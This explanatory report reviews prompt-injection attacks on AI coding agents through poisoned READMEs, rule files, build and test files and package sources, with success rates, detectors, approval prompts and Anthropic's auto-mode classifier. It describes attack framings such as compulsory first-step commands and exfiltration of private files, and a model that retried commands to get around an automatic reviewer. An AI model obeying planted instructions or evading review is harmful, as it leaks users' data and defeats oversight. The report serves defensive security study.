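| Check sources and flag any extra index | 93% | 0% |

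The instructions that mentioned package sources helped with sources but not with versions. Telling Sonnet to check each version against known flaws raised its result from 2 of 10 to 10 of 10, in a test of only one package.

The gain on the hidden index is probably smaller than it looks in the table. In the main experiment, the same three Codex models had caught it in 9 of 30 runs without any security instruction, so 0% was a low starting point. The most successful wording also named the exact trick in the test, so a developer would have to know in advance what to warn about. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test whether an attacker could write a README that persuades the agent to ignore the instruction.

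### The pre-install check

A program that inspects the command before it runs doesn't depend on the model's attention. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one for Claude Code in about 400 lines of Python. When the agent proposes a pip install command, the harness passes it to the program, which can block it and return a reason. The program makes seven checks:

- whether the name is close to that of a popular package
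- whether the package exists on PyPI
- whether the package first appeared less than 30 days ago
- whether the command uses an index outside a short trusted list
- whether a package list contains a hidden index
- whether the command changes the installer's settings file
- whether a public database lists a repairable flaw in the requested version

The check caught ten of the eleven scenarios tested. It missed the package suggested by an error message, because that package exists on PyPI and its name is spelled correctly. All nine pairings had refused to install that package without the check, so in these tests the check and the model together stopped all eleven.

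However, Bagmar and Saraf acknowledge that they built the check for these same scenarios, so the result shows that the idea can work but not how well it would handle new attacks. The check examines only pip install commands, including uv's version of them, and lets all others through, including other uv commands that install a project's packages. In one of the ten successes, the scenario with the altered build file, the README tells the agent to run a make command, which then starts pip. By the published description, the check would ignore the make command, and the paper doesn't explain how it caught the attack.

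Another weakness of the published outline is that it accepts any index whose address contains a trusted site's name, so an attacker could include that name in their own address. A finished version should compare the whole host name.

We also don't know how often the check would flag legitimate installations. Bagmar and Saraf report that it wrongly flagged 5 of the 1,000 most popular packages on PyPI. But those packages all come from a trusted index, so the result doesn't measure how often the check would flag a legitimate additional index. PyTorch's index alone appears in more than 10,000 package lists on GitHub. Developers who use such an index would have to add it to the trusted list, or they would see a warning at every installation and probably learn to ignore it.

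Corrupted releases of genuine packages would also pass the checks. Ultralytics 8.3.41 would have passed all seven on its first day, because the package was well known, the flaw database couldn't yet list the problem, and package age is measured from the first release rather than from the version being installed. Bagmar and Saraf cite the 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, another Python package, whose malicious versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours.

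A waiting period would help here. uv can ignore anything uploaded within a set period, such as the last seven days, which would have excluded the LiteLLM versions during those three hours. But this also delays urgent security fixes, and it depends on the index providing accurate upload times, which an attacker running their own index could falsify.

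## How often do the attacks succeed, and what changes the rate?

Published success rates for attacks through project files range from under 10% to over 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in the agent's task, the attacker's goal, and what the researchers counted as a success. Three research demonstrations give enough detail to show this. One tried to steal a file through README instructions, another got code editors to run commands through instruction files, and the third hid malicious code in build and test files.

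### Stealing a file through a README

In a study published in March 2026, Kao and colleagues tested Anthropic's computer-use agent, which can operate a desktop and a terminal. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, an old model by then. They collected 500 README files from public projects, a set they called ReadSecBench, and inserted an instruction to send a private file to an outside server into the setup or requirements section of each. For each condition, they averaged the results over three random draws of 200 READMEs.

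The researchers counted a run as a success only if the right file reached a server they controlled. Even by this strict standard, the agent sent the file in up to 85% of runs. That figure comes from a condition that favoured the attacker, and it may not be the highest. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* gives 84% for an instruction written as a direct command and 91% for one placed two links away from the README.

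Bluntly worded instructions succeeded most often. The agent more often treated suggestions as optional and skipped them. Requests made in the name of the team or company policy had success rates in between. The programming language, the instruction's position in the file and its share of the text made little difference.

How the attack tried to get the file off the machine mattered much more. The table totals the published results for seven attack goals, some of which were to delete traces of the theft.

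| Method | In the README | 1 link away | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell commands | 12 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 13 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| An application such as Google Docs | 17 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 20 of 21 | 14 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 9 of 21 |
| Email | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 |

The agent was cautious about emailing a private file but would upload it or copy it to a server. Kao and colleagues suggest that it had been trained to treat email as risky but not file transfers, which can do the same damage.

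Each goal had only seven trials at each depth, so the rates are imprecise. An agent that obeyed 65% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of obeying in all seven trials. The drop after two links is clear for applications but much less clear for shell commands.

Kao and colleagues recommend that agents follow at most one level of links in documentation. Their results give little support for this limit, because the attack worked at least as well when the instruction was one link away from the README as when it was in the README. An attacker who knew about the limit would put the instruction on the first linked page.

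### Would a reader or a scanner notice?

Kao and colleagues asked 15 participants from a European university to review three READMEs each to see whether people spot such instructions. None identified the planted text. In 24 of the 45 reviews, participants reported nothing abnormal. In 18 they mentioned only grammar or odd phrasing, and in 3 they had a vague sense that something was inappropriate.

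However, the researchers wanted to imitate ordinary reading, so they asked the participants to look for sentences that needed clarifying, revising or removing, and didn't mention security. The result suggests that a casual reviewer could let a poisoned README through, but it doesn't show what a security reviewer would find. The sample was also small. If one reader in six normally noticed the poisoned text, all 15 participants would still miss it in about one in fifteen such studies.

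The automatic detectors did better than the paper's abstract suggests. The researchers tested twelve scanners from the LLM Guard toolkit, which they describe as rule-based, and six language models. They asked each model only whether the README was safe, and why. The table shows the share of files each detector flagged, leaving out eight scanners that found none of the attacks.

| Detector | Ordinary README | Poisoned README | Poisoned text behind a link |
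|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymize (names, addresses and similar) | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| BanCode (executable code) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| BanSubstrings (listed words) | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| PromptInjection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| GPT o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT o3-mini | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

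The scanners that caught the most attacks are impractical here because they also flag most harmless READMEs, since setup guides normally contain many commands and addresses. Some of the other scanners could not have been expected to detect the attacks, because the researchers had set one to look for violence and another to look for the names of AI companies.

GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of the attacks in the README itself and flagged no ordinary file. The published shares are rounded to the nearest tenth, however, so a false-alarm rate of a few percent could appear as zero. The abstract concludes that neither kind of detector works reliably without too many false alarms, which is too harsh on these two models for text in the README. Text behind a link is a real weakness, though the paper doesn't make clear whether the models ever received the linked page. If they received only the README, the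 obvious improvement is to check every page when the agent fetches it.

### Commands in an instruction file

The often-quoted 84% figure comes from *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which tested Cursor 1.2.2 and GitHub Copilot in VS Code 1.102. Its testing framework, AIShellJack, plants instructions in coding rule files, which developers often download from public collections. The framework has 314 attack texts based on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. The researchers removed openly hostile words from the descriptions but did little else to disguise the attacks.

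In the main tests, they asked the editor to refactor a project (reorganise its code) according to the rule file. They had turned on automatic approval, so no prompt could stop a command. Cursor, choosing its own model, followed between 66.9% and 84.1% of the attack texts, depending on the project. On one of the five projects they also compared editors and models:

| Model | Cursor | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
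| Chosen by Cursor | 83.4% | Not applicable |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

Gemini was the more vulnerable model in Cursor but the less vulnerable one in Copilot. As in the install tests, a model's vulnerability in one harness didn't predict its vulnerability in another. The researchers ran each attack only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

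An attack counted as successful if the editor ran the target command, even if the command failed or stopped halfway. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and found that about 90% of the counted attacks had done everything intended. If that share holds across all the results, the highest success rate would drop from 84% to roughly 75% if only completed attacks counted.

The 314 attacks also varied widely in how much harm they could do. Cursor carried out 255 of 280 attempts at "discovery", which can be as mild as listing the computer's environment variables, but only 25 of 45 attempts to send data out. An average over all the attacks counts each one equally, regardless of harm.

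Small changes in how the command was presented had a large effect on the success rate. Liu and colleagues reran 20 attacks with different framings. When a heading presented the command as a compulsory first step, 17 of the 20 worked. When the only justification left was that the command was for debugging, none did. Reviewers can treat a compulsory first command as a warning sign, since few legitimate instruction files need one. But an attacker who tries more wordings than the researchers did might find a less conspicuous one that also works.

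The user's request had little effect on the success rate. For each of five requests, including one to rewrite the README, 15 to 19 of the 20 attacks succeeded. The editor read the rule file for every request, and the file contained an instruction to run the attacker's command first.

Liu and colleagues also tried to get around restrictions on terminal commands by telling Cursor to write the attack into a source file. In 277 of 314 cases (88%), the file contained code matching the attack. They counted this code whether or not it ran, so 88% isn't the attack's success rate.

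### What has changed since 2025?

AIShellJack's percentages are for products from mid-2025. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) repeats the 41% to 84% range for the same versions of Cursor and Copilot, so its figures aren't from a new test.

*CARI*, published in October 2026, reports newer results for different attacks. It tested them first on mini-swe-agent, a bare research harness, and then on two commercial products with the same models. With GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate fell from 84.7% in mini-swe-agent to 61.3% in Codex. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 98.0% in mini-swe-agent to 58.7% in Claude Code.

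These averages combine attack goals with very different success rates. Attempts to change file permissions or add an attacker's login key never succeeded in either product, while attempts to collect the computer's network address or clear the agent's history always did. Attempts to get the agent to install an untrusted package succeeded in 93% to 100% of runs, which fits the weakness with package sources in Bagmar and Saraf's tests.

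That could mean the products now refuse the more dangerous actions. But the attacks that failed were also the ones whose text named sensitive commands or files, so the agents may have reacted to the wording. In 2025, four of the five combinations of editor and model tested in AIShellJack ran a command that overwrote the file of login keys. The change since then is encouraging, but AIShellJack included only one attack of that kind, and the two studies used different texts.

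### The job changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (August 2026) kept the attack nearly constant and varied what the user did. Their benchmark, CIPR, has 1,920 test cases, which combine 20 real projects with four jobs, four ways of phrasing the request, three sets of skills and rules, and two ways of hiding the attack. The main tests used Codex with GPT-5.4 and full permission to act.

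The attack code was hidden in a build file or a test file and, when run, sent a system file to the researchers' server. The agent only had to run the file, as it might while following an ordinary setup guide, so the attack needed no persuasive text. An attack succeeded if the server received the data. GPT-4o judged from the record of each run whether the agent had warned about the attack, and human judgements of 192 runs gave the same overall warning rate.

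| Job | Attack succeeded | Agent warned | Job done without the attack succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 9.4% | 34.9% |
| Prepare the environment | 24.9% | 34.9% | 50.0% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 1.5% | 36.7% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 1.3% | 44.7% |

Zhu and colleagues describe the difference between jobs as 4.5-fold, but their rates of 45.5 and 8.6 differ by a factor of about 5.3. No other pair of rates in the table has a ratio of 4.5.

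For three of the jobs, the malicious code was in the test file, so they can be compared fairly directly. An agent that has to run the tests will probably run the poisoned one, while an agent fixing a bug may run only a few tests or none. The job of preparing the environment is harder to compare with these because its malicious code was in the build file. Zhu and colleagues argue that agents inspect build files as settings but treat test files as code to run. That may be right, but the experiment changed the job and the file together, so it can't separate their effects.

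The attack seems to succeed less often when the agent reads the build file before using it. In the setup runs without skills or rules, it succeeded in 37 of the 140 runs where the agent had read the poisoned file and, going by the published rates, in 11 of the 22 where it hadn't. This is weak evidence because the agent left the file unread in so few runs. Reading the file didn't give the same protection when the task was to run the tests, where the attack succeeded in 59 of the 115 runs in which the agent had read it.

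### Do vague requests make agents safer?

Very short, underspecified requests lowered the attack's success rate from 25.8% to 20.5%. Zhu and colleagues give two incompatible explanations. In their main results, they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more and discover the malicious file. In the abstract and a later case study, they argue that the agent does less work and stops before it runs the file.

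The second explanation fits the data better. Warnings fell slightly, from 12.7% to 10.6%, when they should have risen if agents were discovering more attacks. Agents read the poisoned file about as often as before but completed fewer jobs. In the case study, the agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after a terse request, compared with 52 tool calls and six test commands after the normal one.

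That case study isn't typical of the overall result, though. It seems to come from a job to resolve a reported issue, and terse requests didn't lower the attack's success across the two issue-fixing jobs. They lowered it in environment setup, from about 29% to 13%, and in running tests, from about 51% to 42%. The effect could also be partly chance, because with three styles compared against the normal wording, at least one result this strong would appear about one time in ten even if style made no difference.

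A developer gains little from writing vaguer requests. Codex did the job without falling for the attack in 42.5% of runs with the normal wording and 40.5% with the terse wording.

### What written security rules changed

Zhu and colleagues gave some runs ordinary skills and others the same skills with security rules, such as a ban on running unverified code. The attack succeeded in 25.5% of runs with skills alone and 22.3% of runs with the rules added, a difference small enough to be chance. Without any skills or rules, it succeeded in 22.6%. Agents warned in 10.1% of runs with skills alone and 14.8% with the rules added, but Zhu and colleagues explain that the warnings often came after the malicious code had already run.

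The results by job are more mixed. In environment setup, the attack succeeded in about 30% of runs with no skills or rules and 19% of runs with security rules. In bug fixing, the rate rose from about 4% without them to 12% with security rules. These comparisons were unplanned, and the skills may have led the agent to run more tests. The setup result would be worth testing again because poisoned documentation most often targets that job.

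The low rates for other agents are also hard to interpret. Without skills or rules, the attack succeeded in 7.7% of runs in OpenCode, an open-source agent, compared with 22.6% in Codex with the same GPT-5.4 model. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 6.6%, and Zhu and colleagues call it the most resistant. But by their count, it completed none of its 610 jobs. An agent that gets stuck early may never reach the malicious code, so its low rate doesn't show that it recognised the danger.

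The completion figures themselves look unreliable. For Codex without skills, one part of the paper gives 64.3% and another 36.8%.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

The table shows why the headline attack success rates, 45.5% for Codex and 84% for Cursor, don't mean that Codex is about twice as safe.

| | Kao and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2026 | September 2025 | August 2026 |
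| Main agent | Anthropic's computer-use agent, Sonnet 3.7 | Cursor and Copilot, several models | Codex, GPT-5.4 |
| Where the attack was | Instruction in a README or linked page | Order in an instruction file | Code in a build or test file |
| Attacker's goal | Steal a private file | Run any of 314 commands | Send out a system file |
| Counted as success | The file arrived | The target command ran, even incompletely | The data arrived |
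| Main figures | Up to 85% | 41% to 84% | 8.6% to 45.5%, by job |

Changing only the definition of success can reverse a result. Kao and colleagues also tried OpenDevin, another open-source agent. It found the right file and issued the command to send it, but its container blocked the connection, so nothing left the machine. The attack failed by their standard but would have succeeded by the one Liu and colleagues used.

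In a separate simulation by Kao and colleagues, models from three companies called a function that would have leaked data in 46% to 79% of cases. Those figures measure how often the models attempted a leak, whereas the 85% also depends on what the agent's environment allows. PoisonedSkills also found a gap between how often agents wrote malicious code and how often they ran it.

Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than comparisons between studies, because the researchers changed fewer things at once. AIShellJack is good evidence that the framing of an instruction affects the success rate, and CIPR is good evidence that the user's task does. The two papers seem to disagree about the effect of the task because AIShellJack put its instruction in a file that the editor consulted for every task, while CIPR's code ran only if the task led the agent to the poisoned file.

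A high success rate for one particular attack can matter more than the average, because an attacker can test many versions of a payload on their own copy of an agent and publish the one that works.

### From success rate to risk

All these rates assume that the agent has already met a poisoned file. To estimate how often a company will be compromised, we also need to know how often that happens:

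expected compromises = number of jobs × share of jobs that involve a poisoned file × success rate

At a hypothetical company, 200 developers each have an agent set up five unfamiliar projects a week for 50 weeks, which makes 50,000 setups a year. If one project in 10,000 is poisoned and the attack succeeds 25% of the time, the agents would set up five poisoned projects a year, and the company could expect 1.25 compromises. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption, and it assumes that each setup is independent.

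| Poisoned projects (invented or borrowed) | Success rate (invented) | Expected compromises a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 1.25 | 71% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 12.5% | 0.625 | 46% |
| 1 in 500,000 | 25% | 0.025 | 2.5% |

The exposure figure in the last row comes from a real count. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) searched the READMEs of the two million most-starred projects on GitHub for hidden text aimed at AI and found four attacks, or one per 500,000 projects.

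That figure is probably too low for this purpose, because it counts only text that GitHub doesn't display. It would leave out visible setup steps like those in ReadSecBench, as well as 0DIN's repository. Attackers may also prefer obscure projects with few readers. The true exposure could therefore be many times higher, and nobody has measured it. In this example, that uncertainty matters far more than whether attacks on an agent succeed 12.5% or 25% of the time.

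Nakibly and Babo also examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments and found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million. More than half targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort issues or review changes, and one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields. In July 2026, for example, someone opened an ordinary-looking bug report on Google's Gemini CLI project with a hidden instruction to leak an access token. A maintainer whose agent reads every new issue faces a much higher risk than the average.

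The real attacks were also weaker than the researchers' own. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks on five current models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them and the other four carried out none.

Low exposure also makes detectors harder to use. The invented company from earlier had five poisoned projects among its 50,000 setups. If its detector caught 90% of poisoned projects and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, it would raise about 500 false alarms a year and only four or five real ones.

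For a targeted attack, exposure is almost certain. Suppose an attacker sends a poisoned project to 20 developers as a fake job test, like the coding challenge Google Cloud described. At a success rate of 10%, the chance of compromising at least one of them is 88%, and at 1% it is 18%. These calculations again treat the attempts as independent. If all 20 developers use the same agent with the same settings, the agent may resist every time or fail every time, and the attacker can find out which by testing it first.

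## Do model training, warnings and approval prompts stop it?

Model training, warnings and approval prompts stop many attacks, and the best models now resist nearly every planted instruction that testers try only once. But each defence works only if the model reading the text, the user looking at a command, or a second model checking the command recognises the danger. A setup step in a poisoned README can look the same as a legitimate one, which leaves all of them with little evidence of danger.

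### Training the model to resist

AI companies train their models to ignore instructions planted in the material they read. OpenAI does this with GPT-Red, an automated system that attacks the model during training so that the model learns to resist while still finishing the user's task. Companies publish the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model.

In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-Red's indirect injections succeeded 0.21% of the time against Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower figure probably overstates Astra's resistance, because OpenAI trained the model with the same kind of attacker. OpenAI doesn't state whether GPT-Red adapted its attacks to Astra during the test. Both percentages are success rates in a test and don't give the probability of a real breach, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection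 Gains and Agent Risks* points out about the earlier figure.

The security firm Gray Swan also tested Astra, using 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. The contests took place months before Astra's release, so the attackers probably hadn't adapted their attacks to it. The test mixed coding with tool use and computer use, and OpenAI gives no separate figure for coding.

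Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it performed similarly to Opus 5 or better in every prompt-injection test, but gives no percentages. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes attack success rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. That 2.0% is not comparable with Astra's 8.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two companies can't have measured quite the same thing.

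Results for coding alone are scarcer:

| Model | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Success rate in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 200 | Not stated | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, tested by June 2026 | 200 per scenario | Yes | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 200 per scenario | Yes | 0.41% |

The figure for Opus 4.6 comes from VentureBeat and the other two from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read Anthropic's 319-page card. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but did worse, either because it was easier to fool or because the attacks had improved, so the earlier zero did not guarantee the same result later. The zero also didn't carry over to other kinds of work. When Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts.

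Smaller models have begun to catch up with larger ones in resisting these attacks. Shmueli's test of Context Hub in March 2026 found Haiku, Anthropic's cheapest line, far more vulnerable than Opus. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Haiku 5.5 now largely matches Anthropic's frontier models at resisting adaptive attackers in coding.

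That doesn't hold for every model a developer might use in an agent. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports results from Gray Swan's public tracker, which measures the chance of compromise across 15 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 2.3%, and Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest, 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a figure of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A team that switches its agent to one of these open models to save money may lose most of the protection that training provides.

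### How a low rate grows

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one attempt's outcome tells us nothing about the next. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For Opus 5, the chance that a single attempt succeeds (p) is 0.2%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3%, over 15 attempts and about 33% over 200. These results depend heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, which can be checked against published results. The measured figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the two later models come from Schneier.

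| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula is roughly right for a few attempts but far too pessimistic for many attempts, probably because the single-attempt rate is an average over very different scenarios. If an attack never succeeds in half the scenarios and succeeds one time in ten in the other half, the average is 5%. After a hundred attempts at each scenario, the attack will have succeeded in nearly all of the vulnerable half and none of the rest, so the total will be near 50%, whereas the formula gives over 99%.

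An attacker can do better than these figures by practising on their own copy of the agent and learning from each failure. Once the page is published, they may need only one attempt per victim.

Digital Applied doesn't make clear whether Fable 5's 0.41% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds or the chance that at least one of 200 attempts on a scenario does. If it is the rate per attempt, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. If it covers all 200, Fable 5 is close to immune to that particular attacker.

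Nobody claims to have stopped prompt injection completely. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack on its browser agent in 129 scenarios, but also that OpenAI has admitted the problem may never be fully solved.

### What an approval prompt shows

If the model follows the planted text, the harness can still pause and ask the user for approval. A typical approval prompt shows the literal command to be run or the file to be changed, with buttons to allow or refuse. This may give the user little idea of what the action will do.

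An approval prompt to run a project's setup script shows the script's name but not the instructions inside it. The script may start other programs in the project, and those may download further instructions. An agent could display the script and the programs it calls, as 0DIN recommends, but nobody can review instructions that an attacker hasn't uploaded yet. Package installs have the same problem, since one short command can install dozens of packages it doesn't name.

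Approval prompts are sometimes wrong. In the GhostApproval attacks, the prompt named the wrong file, so even an attentive user would have approved the change.

### How often people say yes

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. Security writers attribute such rates to approval fatigue, in which people who see the same kind of question all day stop reading it.

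The approval rate alone can't prove that this has happened. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they evidently read some dialogues, though a plan is also easier to disagree with than a routine command.

An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with Claude Code and replaced one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

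The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose, so people may take more care on their own machines. But the commands were openly dangerous, whereas a good attacker picks one that looks routine. Anthropic also had a product to promote. It published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic check.

Many users have already switched off some of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written at least one rule that lets certain shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, but doesn't make clear whether those are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. Either way, the setting that Lakera's attack on Cursor relied on is common among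 Claude Code users. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts off.

### Letting a second model decide

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode by default. In this mode a classifier, a model that sorts actions into allowed and blocked, takes over most of the user's approvals. If a developer asks for an unfamiliar project to be set up, the process runs as follows:

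1. The agent opens the README. A separate check, called a probe, scans the text for attempts to hijack the agent. If it finds one, it adds a warning that tells the agent to treat the text with suspicion and return to what the user asked for.
2. The agent proposes an action. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without review. Shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine go to the classifier.
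3. The classifier makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before deciding finally.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent has to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and everything the agent has read, so neither instructions planted in a README nor a deceived agent's arguments reach the classifier directly. If planted text leads the agent to send a password file to a stranger's website, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for this.

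The same design leaves a gap for poisoned projects. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script's contents, because they are part of the agent's actions. But the classifier doesn't receive what the agent reads, so for a script that came with the project, it gets only the command that starts it. In the AI Now Institute's test, a malicious script got past an automatic check of this kind.

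Anthropic's default rules widen the gap. The classifier trusts the developer's current project and lets the agent install any package already on the project's list. These exceptions make sense for a company's own code, where blocking every listed package would make the tool useless, but in a stranger's project the attacker may have written the list. Another default rule blocks code cloned from outside projects, but Anthropic doesn't explain how it applies when the cloned project is the one the developer has opened.

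### How often the classifier is wrong

| Test of Anthropic's classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| 52 real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | Missed 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| The dangerous commands shown to the 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
| Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Missed 7%, down from 12% |

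The 17% comes from about nine misses, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history.

None of these tests measures the most important case here, a plausible install or test command in a poisoned project. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes. Anthropic also gives no error rate for the probe that adds warnings, and a simple instruction to run the setup script contains no obvious hijacking attempt for the probe to detect.

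Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, including 800 that the human testers had approved. The testers stopped only 6 that it had allowed, so a tester's review of every command the classifier let through would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. At least for openly dangerous commands, having an inattentive person check what the classifier allows would catch very few more.

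Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test 72 injection scenarios, ten times each. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. We can learn little about auto mode from this result, because the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's models even without an approval check. And with only 72 scenarios tested, auto mode could still be vulnerable in about 4% of similar ones. The attacks were also designed to beat an older model, Opus 4.7, which wasn't in the comparison.

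The results for OpenAI's Codex are more useful for judging approval checks in general. Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a second model reviews certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. With GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when Codex had full access and in 5.83% with Auto-review on, a reduction of about two-thirds. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a newer version.

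A block also fails if the agent gets around it. OpenAI found that Sol tried to get around Auto-review's refusal in 5% of test runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, while Astra never did. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommends using auto mode in isolated environments and advises people to review changes to high-stakes systems themselves.

### What trusting a folder means

Before any of these checks, many editors and agents ask whether the user trusts the project folder. They usually ask when the user first opens the folder and has read little or nothing in it. Depending on the product, a single yes may let the agent load the project's instruction file, let the editor apply the project's settings and run its start-up commands, and let the harness start the MCP servers the project lists.

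The user approves a folder once, but its contents can change afterwards. A later update may add an instruction file or a start-up command, or a malicious package may write one, as in NVIDIA's test. Unless the product prompts the user again, the earlier approval covers the new file. Auto mode also treats the current project as trusted, so the same approval carries over to the classifier's decisions.

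Refusing also limits the developer, who opened the project to run it, because an agent in restricted mode can do little more than read and explain. Forever's Weizman had a point when he said that people simply click through.

### Who is responsible?

Vendors often respond to reports of these attacks by saying that the user chose to trust the code. Researchers answer that someone who agrees to open a folder hasn't agreed to let an agent follow whatever instructions its files contain. One way to test both positions is to ask what would have happened to a careful person who followed the same README by hand.

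| What the project leads to | Would a careful person be compromised too? | Who has the better case |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a genuine package that someone has corrupted | Almost certainly | Vendors |
| Running a setup script that fetches hidden commands | Perhaps, unless they read the script first | Neither, without knowing what the agent showed the user |
| Obeying tiny hidden text that asks for passwords | No | Researchers |
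| Changing a sensitive file disguised as project settings | Probably not, if the editor showed the real file | Researchers |

The vendors are right that an agent can't make a malicious package safe, which was OpenAI's main point in its reply to NVIDIA. That problem is best fixed mostly in package indexes and installers.

Their argument fails when the agent does something the user didn't request and couldn't have noticed. Nobody following an integration guide would send their own passwords to an unknown address because of a line in one-point type. The agent creates the risk by treating that line as an instruction, and the user's general answer about the folder isn't consent to sending the passwords.

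The setup script falls in between, and it shows a weakness in the comparison. A careful person might open the script, but many developers wouldn't, and it seems unfair to hold an agent to a standard that few of its users meet. Still, people delegate the job so that they don't have to look, so a vendor that offers to do it can reasonably be expected to do some of the checking, or at least to show the user what went unchecked.

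In July 2026, Anthropic disputed Wiz's GhostApproval report, partly because the developer had approved the edit. But in August it published evidence that people approve nearly everything, including most of the plainly dangerous commands in its experiment. Approval is therefore poor evidence that the user understood what would happen, though it may still determine who is responsible under a product's terms.

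### What better recognition can't rule out

Models and classifiers are best at recognizing an attack when the harmful action doesn't fit the task. Setting up a web application doesn't require sending passwords to a stranger or adding someone else's login key, so a well-trained model or a classifier has good reason to stop, however the README words the request. Further training should make these attacks succeed even less often. Clearer approval prompts would also help, by showing the real file, the package's source and the script behind a command.

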